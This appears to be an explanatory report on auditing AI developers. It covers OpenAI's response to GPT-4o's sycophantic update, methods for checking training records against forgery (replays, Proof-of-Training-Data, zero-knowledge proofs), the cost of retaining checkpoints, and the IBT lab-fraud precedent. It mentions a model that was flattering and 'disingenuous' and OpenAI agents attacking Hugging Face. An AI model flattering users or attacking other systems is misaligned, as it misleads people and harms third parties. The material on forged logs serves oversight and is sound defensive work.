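The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin". In a blog entry that shares the second post's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he compared that post to a good post-mortem of a service outage, which engineers write to explain a failure and prevent it from happening again.

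Lawyers can use the same explanations against the company. A Lawdragon (2026) profile on the website of Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, quotes OpenAI's admission that the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". The Carrier complaint also uses OpenAI's words. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states cite the company's recent admissions about a different incident, its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company should say less next time. They might also discourage testers from putting doubts in writing, which would be worse for an auditor than leaving the records unpublished.

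OpenAI still publishes such accounts. It released its six incident reports in September 2026, when it already faced many lawsuits. But those reports described what models did, and an account of people overruling their own testers is probably riskier to publish. If developers become more secretive, courts can still force them to produce records, but this may take years and would cover only incidents that lead to a case.

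### What OpenAI changed

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try an update early
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

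In the first post, it had also said that it would change how it used feedback, to put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

Outsiders can check some of these promises. Volunteers know whether OpenAI has offered them early access, and anyone can read the release notes. An unannounced update is harder to spot, because a change in ChatGPT's answers could have other causes. The weight on long-term satisfaction is a training setting, so an auditor would need the configuration files to verify it.

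Outsiders can also test the models OpenAI releases. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues but failed to pick up harmful patterns over longer conversations, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. An MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 performed significantly better in simulated mental health crises. These results suggest that the product became safer in some respects, but they do not show how OpenAI now decides what to launch.

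Older versions of GPT-4o have become harder to test. OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the deadline for retiring the model, according to *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026). The April update had been the default for only a few days before OpenAI rolled it back. If OpenAI kept the checkpoints, an auditor could still run a modern sycophancy test on both the update and the version that OpenAI restored, and measure how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

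The commercial pressure behind the launch continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This makes the promise to block launches the most important one to check, and the hardest. Most launches would provide little evidence, because the old and new rules would lead to the same decision whenever testers and user metrics agreed. An auditor would have to search the records of every update since May 2025 for one that users liked and testers didn't, then check whether OpenAI held it back.

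## Replaying parts of a run to check the record against the model

An auditor who obtains a developer's training records still has to check whether they describe the run that produced the released model. Suppose Northlake, the invented company from the example of tracing a model through its runs, trained its Heron model partly on data it had promised not to use. It could then write a false record that lists only permitted data and includes plausible checkpoints and a smooth loss curve. If Northlake used the real weights as the last checkpoint in this record, that checkpoint's hash would match the hash of the released weights.

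The most direct test is a replay, in which the auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the record lists for the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Replaying the whole run would be the most thorough check, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to replay only a small part of a run.

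### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the first formal method of this kind. They had two uses in mind. The owner of a stolen model could prove that it had trained the model, and a company could check training that it had handed to other people's computers. The method works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. It publishes a signed and encrypted copy of this log, so that nobody can later claim to have published it first.
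2. The auditor checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether each layer's weights look like draws from the stated distribution. If the run started from another model, the developer has to supply a log for that model too.
3. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and picks out the largest moves in each pass through the data.
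4. The auditor replays those stretches and accepts the log if each result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint.

The largest changes to the weights are the best ones to check because honest training usually proceeds in small steps. A forger who skips some of the work has to make the same total change in fewer steps, which tends to make some of those steps unusually large. The developer can keep its data private until the auditor asks for particular batches, since the auditor could use the hashes to detect any substitution.

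Jia and colleagues wanted a false log to take at least as much work to produce as an honest one. Later researchers found ways to pass the check with less work, as the title of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) suggests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery and use on very large models as unsolved problems.

Even without these weaknesses, the cost of forging a record would be a poor safeguard in an audit. Someone who steals a model wants to avoid paying for training, but a developer that has already trained its model may be willing to spend much more to hide what went into it.

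### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer should be unable to find a second data set that could plausibly have produced the same model, however much it spends within practical limits. Their method starts before training, when the developer calculates a random seed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

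H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, and ∘ means joining one hash to the next. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order stay out of training and serve as the held-out set.

If Northlake removed a single document from its list, the seed would change, and so would the starting weights and the entire order of the documents. The false list would not fit the checkpoints from the real run. The seed also prevents the developer from passing off another model's weights as a random start, which can easily go undetected in compute records and loss curves. But the developer has to use this seed from the first step, so an auditor can't add the protection to a run that has already finished.

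After the run, the developer gives the auditor the training transcript, including the data and checkpoints. The first check is the distance between each checkpoint and the next, as in Proof-of-Learning. The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where d is a piece of training text and W a checkpoint. If the model's loss is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.15 on d, then M is 0.05. The useful quantity is how much M rises from one checkpoint to the next:

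ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

ΔM should usually be higher for text that the model saw between those two checkpoints than for text from elsewhere in the run. The auditor can test this by finding the median ΔM for a sample from the whole run, then counting how many pieces from the listed segment exceed it. If the listed order were false, about half would. With 100 pieces, 65 or more would exceed the median by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

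A similar comparison gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out text falls in the lowest tenth of the held-out ΔM values. If 2% of the listed training text falls that low, the developer could have skipped at most about 20% of it (2 ÷ 10).

These checks are cheap enough to run on every segment. The auditor then replays any segments that look suspicious, plus a few random ones, because a developer that added data to every segment might leave none that stood out. The result of a replay is a normalised distance:

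D = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If the recorded run and the replay each moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, D is 0.02. The auditor accepts the segment if D is below a tolerance set in advance.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Choi and colleagues tested the method on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

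On average, the model had memorised each segment best at the checkpoint immediately after it, and the effect then faded. The pattern was still visible when the researchers sampled only 1% of the data. They found the same effect in three Pythia models, and it was clearer in larger models. By the end of training, when the learning rate was low, it had almost disappeared in the smallest model (70 million parameters) but was still clear in the largest (1 billion).

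The new tests increased the run's computation by 1.3%. For each segment, the auditor calculates the loss on 1% of the text at two checkpoints, and on two comparison samples of the same size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the four calculations add 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This figure excludes replays, and replaying one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

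The researchers then made false records of several kinds:

| False record | What the checks showed |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Checkpoints calculated by blending others | Normal-looking loss, but no memory of the listed data |
| Part of the listed data left out | Too little memorisation, even with 5% missing |
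| One segment with 50% more web text, or 5% more text in the form of computer code | Nothing in the memorisation test, but a larger move in the weights and a mismatch on replay |

The memorisation test can't find extra data because the auditor doesn't know which text to try. Replays can find it, but only in the segments the auditor chooses. Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as small direct changes to the weights. The method therefore can't yet rule out that a model was trained on a particular copyrighted book or has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They also warn that someone might defeat the checks by combining several kinds of forgery, and describe the method as an opening proposal without a proof of security.

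The Apertus team's Goldfish loss probably wouldn't defeat the memorisation test, because it leaves out so few tokens that the model's average loss on text it recently trained on should still fall.

### Why a replay needs a tolerance

Even an honest replay rarely produces exactly the same weights, because rounding depends on the order in which processors add numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A training run involves a huge number of such sums, and their order can depend on which part of a processor finishes first.

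The auditor therefore has to set a tolerance above this noise but far below the distance between two separate runs. Honest developers will fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, and false records will pass if it is too loose. Distance also reduces all the weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes.

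Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed that a forged log can pass a check that allows some tolerance. For models trained on two standard sets of small images, they could produce a log that passed the check while omitting a given image. This worked for at least 98.8% of the images in one set and 87.8% in the other, but failed for unusual images, which have no close substitutes. Choi and colleagues say that fixing the data order in advance rules out forgeries of this type.

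One solution is to remove the noise. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that software settings can make training exactly repeatable while slowing it by 1.6% to 8.2%, for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 processors. An auditor could then reject any difference, and even one extra document would probably show up if it was in a segment the auditor replayed. The slowdown is much larger when developers split single layers of a model across processors, because existing repeatable settings then reduce communication speed between processors by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes new software to avoid this.

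Exact repetition is also difficult if the auditor has different hardware. *OVIG* (2026) allows for differences between the results of honest runs. It compares the gradients, which are the corrections calculated during training, instead of only the distance between the final weights. This gives the auditor more detail for judging whether a difference looks like ordinary noise.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

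Proof-of-Training-Data requires the developer to have its data before calculating the seed. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. A developer with a run like Apertus's could calculate a new seed whenever it changed the data mixture. But in reinforcement learning the model generates its rollouts during the run, so the developer can't hash them or fix their order in advance.

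An auditor could replay parts of a reinforcement learning run if the developer had kept the rollouts, the scores and the full training state. The replay would show whether those rollouts and scores led to the next checkpoint, but not whether the model wrote the rollouts or the grader gave those scores. The auditor could check the scores by rerunning the saved grader. Regenerating the rollouts is less reliable because the same seed doesn't always produce the same text. This is a large gap in the method, since reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what frontier models can do.

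### How many stretches to replay

The odds work as they do for random chip inspections. If a share s of a run's segments is false, the chance that k random replays miss them all is at most

(1 − s)ᵏ

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on three kinds of small network, none of which was a language model. For some runs, they trained for only part of the stated time and made up the rest of the record. The auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps each.

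| Share of the run made up | Chance of passing, by the formula | Share that passed the replays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The formula therefore gives a reasonable guide, although luck raised the pass rate for one network. The auditor's tolerance for error also let a false segment pass. The forger had completed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the replay gave an error of 0.58, but the auditor had to accept any error below 0.65 because of noise in that network's calculations.

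Nguyen and colleagues also tried to catch false records without replays, using statistics about the gradients at each step. They trained a reference model and compared the submitted record with it, looking for anything unusual. This caught strong interference with the gradients but didn't distinguish made-up stretches from honest ones. Given one made-up record and one honest one, the best detector rated the made-up one as more suspicious only 56% of the time. A record that looks normal is therefore very weak evidence that the training took place.

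The reference model also greatly increased the computing the full procedure needed. It took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the submitted model, while the replays for each submission took less than 1.5 seconds. An auditor of a large language model would have good reason to skip the reference run and use the computing time for replays.

The checkpoints of Apertus 70B divide its run into about 4,400 stretches. If 10% of them were false, an auditor would need 29 random replays for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would use about 0.7% of the original computing. If 1% were false, the auditor would need about 300 replays, or 7% of the computing, for the same chance. If only one stretch were false, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run. These figures assume that every replay of a false stretch exposes it and that the developer kept the full training state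 for each starting point.

The auditor must also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues note that their procedure doesn't yet require this, so a developer could submit genuine segments from one run and the finished model from another. The auditor can prevent this by matching the hash at the end of each segment to the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash to a hash of the released weights. The auditor should choose the segments only after the developer has committed to the whole record. Otherwise, the developer would know which parts it could safely falsify.

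### Checking while the run is still going

An auditor may not have thousands of processors for replays. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the developer's own machines do most of the work during training:

1. At every step, software records short fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimiser's memory, before and after the update.
2. It links each record to the previous one with a hash, so nobody can alter an earlier step without breaking the chain.
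3. It repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, and checks that the declared training code gives the recorded result.
4. The auditor later checks the chain and confirms that it ends at the released model.

Because the software checks single steps instead of long stretches, it can find smaller deviations. If a developer falsified 300 steps, which is less than 0.03% of the steps in a run as long as Apertus 70B's, a 1% sample would have about a 5% chance of missing them all.

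Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. It detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at amounts that earlier research had found were enough to corrupt a model. The largest run took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. That may be too slow for a frontier developer, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a check has to add less than 10% to be economically reasonable at that scale.

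The system also depends on a small checking program that runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to resist tampering, and they assume the developer can't copy, change or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of the uses they propose. A government auditing a company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat would want better protection, such as secure hardware.

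### Recognising a model by its training order

Models retain a rough trace of the order of their training data, as well as a brief memory of recent text. Liu and Sharma cite 2025 work by Kuditipudi and colleagues that uses this effect in black-box provenance tests, which need only a model's responses, not its weights.

An auditor could use such a test to look for an undeclared parent model. Suppose another developer had trained on shuffled text and kept a record of the order. If Heron predicted text from late in that order slightly better than text from early in it, the difference would be unlikely to be a coincidence, because the shuffle was random. Northlake would have to explain why its model showed traces of the other developer's run.

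A matching order is evidence that a model learned from the listed data, but it doesn't rule out training on other data too. Liu and Sharma say this is why such statistical tests are poor at detecting added data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to check training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes methods for proving that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. Checking the proof usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the auditor learns that the claim is true without learning the private data or weights behind it.

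Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that producing these proofs makes training take about 500,000 times as much computation. At that rate, the 6 million GPU hours for Apertus 70B would become 3 trillion. Systems that cover full training have handled models with tens of millions of parameters. One system has handled a model with 13 billion, but it proved only a single step of LoRA fine-tuning, which took about 250 seconds.

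Existing proofs also describe a slightly different calculation from the one the processors performed. They need exact arithmetic, so researchers first convert the model to a simpler number format. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know what the hardware did.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only randomly chosen parts of a run, using the processors' actual number formats. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and design. During training, it would publish hashes of the intermediate results at every step. A device under the auditor's control would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a consistent set of results. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a prototype would take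 around three years. Nobody has built the system, and the design excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Method | Largest model tested | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation test | 1 billion parameters | Training data and neighbouring checkpoints |
| Proof-of-Training-Data with replays | 124 million | A seed fixed before training, and hardware for replays |
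| Random replays with a reference run | 500,000 | More computing than one full retraining |
| Fingerprints and replays during training | 2.02 billion | A checking program the developer can't forge |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Tens of millions | Far more computing than the training itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one LoRA step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |

The largest full-training test used a model about one thirty-fifth the size of Apertus 70B. Replays are no less informative for larger models, and the memorisation effect is clearer, so the main obstacles to using them at that scale are practical. The auditor needs suitable hardware, the full training state and access to confidential data and code, perhaps in a secure facility. On-chip snapshots like those Shavit proposed could also tie a transcript to the processors that did the work. The developer has to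 prepare for most of this before the first training step, by deriving the seed from the data, choosing repeatable software settings and deciding which checkpoints to keep in full.

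## What it costs to keep the records

An auditor needs a full training state to replay part of a run, and these states are the largest records a developer can keep. Developers can object that storing enough of them would be too expensive. Public prices can be used to check this for Apertus 70B and for a much larger model.

### The size of a checkpoint

The Swiss AI Initiative lists the precision of Apertus 70B as bfloat16, a format that uses 2 bytes per number. The weights alone therefore take up 140 GB. A run that uses Adam, the most common optimiser, typically needs 14 bytes per parameter to resume:

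- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, which the optimiser updates
- 4 bytes for a running average of past corrections
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares.

At 14 bytes per parameter, the full state of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 980 GB. AdEMAMix, the optimiser the Apertus team used, keeps one more running average than Adam. If this also takes 4 bytes, the full state is 18 bytes per parameter, or 1.26 TB.

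A thousand of these states would take up 1.26 petabytes (PB), and all of the roughly 4,400 that the run produced would take up 5.5 PB. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the checkpoints on the Alps supercomputer's hard-disk system, which they say holds 100 PB, so a complete set would have filled about a twentieth of it.

### The storage bill

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates that come to about $0.02 per gibibyte per month for standard storage and $0.0012 for archive storage. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte, and the sums below are adjusted for this.) Reading data back from the archive costs another $0.05 per gibibyte.

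The Apertus team gives no price for its computer time. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, its 6 million hours would cost $12 million.

The larger model in the table is hypothetical. It has 2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains with Adam on 50 trillion tokens. Training it at the speed the Apertus team measured would take about 26 million GPU hours.

| | Apertus 70B | 2-trillion-parameter model |
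|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | 4 TB |
| Full training state | 1.26 TB | 28 TB |
| 1,000 full states | 1.26 PB | 28 PB |
| Standard storage for a year | $282,000 | $6.3 million |
| Archive storage for a year | $17,000 | $376,000 |
| Reading everything back once | $59,000 | $1.3 million |
| Assumed cost of the run's compute | $12 million | $51 million |
| A year in the archive, as a share of compute | 0.14% | 0.7% |

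Storage is a larger share of the cost for the bigger model because the developer stores every parameter but pays to compute with only a twentieth of them for each token. If the model used all its parameters for every token, compute would cost about $1 billion and storage would cost the same.

Retrieval fees are high relative to monthly storage rates, but an auditor seldom needs to retrieve every file. Reading a file from Google's archive costs as much as storing it there for about 42 months. Rojas (2026), in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*, puts the figure for Amazon's cheapest archive at about 20 months. Retrieving one full state of Apertus 70B would cost $59. Retrieving 300 of them, enough for a thorough set of replays, would cost about $18,000, while the replays themselves would use about $800,000 of compute.

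The auditor can also avoid most transfer fees by renting processors where the developer stores its records. Google charges $0.08 to $0.12 per gibibyte to send data over the internet, but nothing to move it within the same location. Amazon S3 similarly doesn't charge for transfers within a region, including those to another customer's account. Renting processors there also avoids sending the weights over the internet.

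### The other records

Most other records are tiny by comparison. These estimates for Apertus 70B use Google's archive storage prices and rough assumptions about logs and software.

| Record | Assumption | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step log | 100 values for each of 1.1 million steps | 0.9 GB | about 1 cent |
| Code and software | Ten versions at 20 GB each | 0.2 TB | $3 |
| Machine measurements | 20 readings per processor every 10 seconds for 90 days | 0.5 TB | $7 |
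| Training data as tokens | 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each | 60 TB | $800 |
| All checkpoints, weights only | 4,400 at 140 GB | 616 TB | $8,300 |
| All checkpoints, full states | 4,400 at 1.26 TB | 5.5 PB | $74,000 |

Full states dominate if the developer keeps more than about 48 of them. Below that, the largest item is the training data.

Apertus has few rollouts, but the larger model might produce 100 million during reinforcement learning. At 20,000 tokens each, their text would take up 8 TB and cost about $110 a year to archive. Rollouts become expensive to keep when they include more than text. If each one included 100 screenshots of 200 KB, the total would be 2 PB and cost about $27,000 a year.

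### What each saving gives up

Developers can reduce the bill in several ways, but each makes some question harder or impossible for an auditor to answer.

| Saving | What remains for Apertus 70B | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep full states at intervals that double | 13 states, 16 TB | When a change happened late in the run |
| Keep all checkpoints, but only the weights | 616 TB | Whether the listed data leads from one checkpoint to the next |
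| Store compressed differences | about 2.5 PB | Whether a replay gives exactly the same result |
| Keep one full state in 100 and regenerate the rest | 44 states, 55 TB | Quick access, and possibly an exact copy |
| Keep hashes and delete the files | 0.14 MB | What the model could do at any earlier point |

Compression works because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. *BitSnap* (2025) stores one complete checkpoint and then only the changes from it, and reports that this makes the weights 16 times smaller. The optimiser's memory is harder to compress, and *BitSnap* halves it by grouping similar values and rounding them. Since this memory makes up most of a complete checkpoint, the whole file shrinks by only a little more than half.

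Kim and Belyaev (2025), in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*, predict each checkpoint from the one before and then discard some detail by rounding. They call recovery from these files "near-lossless". That is good enough to resume training after a crash, but an auditor who expects a replay to match exactly would have to allow for the rounding. Compressed files also depend on one another, so losing one complete checkpoint could make many later ones unreadable.

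Regenerating a checkpoint costs far more than storing it. On average, 250 steps of the Apertus run took about 1,400 GPU hours, which would cost $2,700 at the assumed price. Archiving the resulting full state costs $17 a year, so the same money would store it for about 160 years. Regeneration makes more sense for the order of the training data, which software can rebuild from a random seed in much less time.

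Hashes cost almost nothing, so developers should keep one for every checkpoint, including those they delete. If a copy of a deleted checkpoint turns up elsewhere, an auditor can use the hash to identify it, but testing for dangerous capabilities requires the checkpoint itself.

### Theft and old software

Every stored checkpoint could be stolen, and some are more dangerous than the released model. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training has most of the final model's knowledge but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. A developer may also have stored versions that it rejected or withdrew for bad behaviour, which are the ones an auditor would want to examine.

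A thief needs only the weights to use a model, not the optimiser's memory. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the weights of Apertus 70B would take about 19 minutes to copy, and those of the 2-trillion-parameter model about nine hours. Limits on outgoing traffic are therefore more useful for large models. Developers can also encrypt old checkpoints, split the keys between two people and have auditors run their tests on site. Some archive services also help a little. Amazon's cheapest archive, for example, requires customers to request a file and wait for it, which gives the developer time to notice an unexpected request.

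These precautions take staff time, but a developer of a closed model already has to protect the weights of its released model. Storing ten more checkpoints under the same protection adds less risk than leaving ten copies scattered across research machines. Checkpoints that are already public, like some of Apertus's, don't need protection from theft.

Stored files are also of little use if nobody can run them. The Apertus team packaged its software in a container, a file of nearly 20 GB that holds the programs and libraries a job needs. An early version had a fault that caused occasional crashes, so the team built a replacement and later moved to a newer release. Faithfully replaying part of the run would require the container version used for that part. The team also changed graphics driver settings and patched the operating system, and the container doesn't include those changes.

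The best way to find out whether an old checkpoint still works is to load it once a year and train it for one step. The team's scaling test on the 70B model needed at least 32 processors to have enough memory. With 32, one step would take about 12 minutes, and even a few hours of testing would cost a few hundred dollars. The developer should also check for damaged files. AWS charges $0.004 per gigabyte, or about $3,700 per petabyte, to recalculate the files' checksums, which are hash-like fingerprints.

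### When a developer has to delete data

Developers sometimes have a legal duty to destroy the records an auditor would want. A recent example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a $1.5 billion fund covering 482,460 works. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic must also destroy the original files it got from the two libraries. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* adds that it must also destroy copies of those files, except scanned copies. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the approval.

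A duty to delete copies of a work could extend to archived training data. Software can turn tokens back into text, so a tokenised book could well count as a copy. Backups and snapshots made for an auditor could count too. A developer that kept its data in one sealed archive might have to open and rewrite the whole archive to remove a few files.

A developer could delete training files and still keep some evidence of what it used. Before destroying a file, it could record the file's title, source, hash and length, along with the training steps that used it. An auditor could check a sample of these entries against the files and sign the list. After the deletion, people could still establish that a book was in the data, but could not search its text or replay the stretches of training that used it.

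Privacy law creates a similar conflict when training data or rollouts contain personal information. Even the list can be a problem, because a title or web address may identify someone. Data licences may also require the developer to delete text when the contract ends. The developer should remove only what the law or licence requires, and record the date, the reason and the number of files removed. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a gap can't tell whether the developer had to delete the files or did so to hide something.

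### A retention schedule

A developer can keep some records for less time than others. The following schedule would preserve most of the evidence at a small fraction of the full cost.

| Records | Keep until | Apertus 70B | 2-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes, logs, settings, software, data lists, test results and decision notes | Ten years after the developer retires the model | 1 TB | 5 TB |
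| Weights from ten turning points in the run | Five years after retirement | 1.4 TB | 40 TB |
| Training data, except what the developer must delete | Five years after retirement | 60 TB | 200 TB |
| Text of all rollouts, and screenshots from 1% | Two years after release | under 1 TB | 28 TB |
| 100 random stretches for replay | Two years after release | 140 TB | 3,200 TB |
| **Archive storage for a year** | | **$2,700** | **$47,000** |

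How long to keep each type of record is a matter of judgement. Keeping rollouts for two years leaves a wide margin, since OpenAI apparently took seven months to discover one incident. Decision notes need to be kept longer, because people were still filing lawsuits about GPT-4o 18 months after the April 2025 update.

For each stretch of training to be replayed, the developer keeps the full state at the start and the weights at the end. To avoid choosing the stretches itself, the developer could send the auditor a hash of each checkpoint as the software saves it. Once the auditor has the hashes for both ends of a stretch, a random draw determines whether the developer keeps that stretch. Apart from the stretches it keeps, the developer needs to hold only the latest few full states at any time and can delete the rest as it normally would. If 3% of the run were false, 100 random stretches would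 have about a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch.

### Is it too expensive?

Keeping two copies of everything in this schedule for five years would cost about $27,000 for Apertus 70B, or 0.2% of the assumed compute cost, and about $470,000 for the larger model, or 0.9%.

Storage prices have been rising. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives have doubled in price, and *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) describes increases of up to 40% on one company's hard-drive systems. The head of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, hopes for a return to normal in 2029, according to *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* (ITPro, 2026). But even if archive prices doubled, five years of storage would cost less than 2% of what the compute cost for either model.

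The objection is much stronger against keeping everything readily accessible. If the larger model's run also produced 4,400 full states, keeping them all in standard storage would cost about $27 million a year, more than half the cost of the run. No developer is likely to agree to that, and an auditor would gain little from it.

Staff time could easily cost more than the disks. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spent a tenth of their time on the Apertus archive, their work would cost $20,000, about seven times the storage bill. This might be a burden for a small developer, although much of the work is setting up a system it could reuse for later models.

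The schedule also covers only the main run, while a developer's experiments can use several times as much computing. The developer could keep the logs, settings and final weights from these experiments. The weights of a thousand 3-billion-parameter trial models would take up 6 TB, which costs about $80 a year to archive.

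## Good Laboratory Practice and the rule of raw data

Laboratories that test drugs and chemicals already have to keep this kind of record. Since 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required them to follow rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which require them to keep the original measurements behind each safety study as well as the final report. The FDA wrote the rules in the 1970s, while it was investigating one of the country's largest testing firms for faking results.

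### The Industrial Bio-Test case

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), of Northbrook, Illinois, tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. It ran about 22,000 studies, more than a third of all toxicology tests done in private American laboratories. The companies sent IBT's reports to regulators, who largely trusted them.

In 1976, the FDA found inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to look at others. The acting commissioner's testimony, in the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), describes an inspection in the last week of June. Adrian Gross, pharmacologist Manfred Hein and a local investigator examined a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug the FDA had approved that March. It seemed to be the only long-term study of whether the drug caused cancer. Among other problems,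 they found:

- missing original records
- doubts about which animal was which
- too little information on how long the animals had lived
- tumours that IBT had not fully reported to the drug's manufacturer, so the FDA had not heard about them either
- departures from the study's protocol.

The FDA's drug reviewers decided they could not rely on the study, but naproxen was still on sale when the acting commissioner testified in March 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearing, said that a lack of proof of safety did not make a product harmful. An auditor should be equally careful with a developer that has lost its training records, because the loss leaves a claim unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

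Former staff later described how IBT filled the gaps. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that for some periods nobody had recorded the rats' body weights. He plotted the weights he could find, and his superior, Paul Wright, made up the missing ones "out of his head". In the final report, the invented weights would have looked the same as the measured ones. Some dead rats had decomposed too far for anyone to examine their tissues, and staff replaced others with live rats without saying so.

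Some of the pressure on IBT came from a client, Monsanto. Letters released in later lawsuits show that in 1975 IBT planned to call one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic." A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT's president agreed.

Estimates of how many studies were invalid vary, and the usual figures come from secondary accounts. The laboratory supplier OnePointe Solutions says that the FDA rejected 618 of the 867 studies it audited (71%). Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion piece based on a meeting transcript, says that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the share at over 80%, and at over 90% by 1983. The agencies may have counted different things. An undated document that appears to be the EPA's own report on its review treats some studies as invalid because the companies had chosen not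 to audit them, so the EPA's higher figures may include studies that nobody had checked.

In 1981, a federal grand jury charged IBT's president and three colleagues with fraud in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*. The indictment concerned a study of TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in deodorant soaps. IBT had left deaths out of its tables and reported a 24-month study, although many of the animals had been in it for much less time. In October 1983, the three colleagues were found guilty of mail fraud, and two of them also of making false statements to the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. *News In Brief* also reported that other laboratories had since found the products in the case safe.

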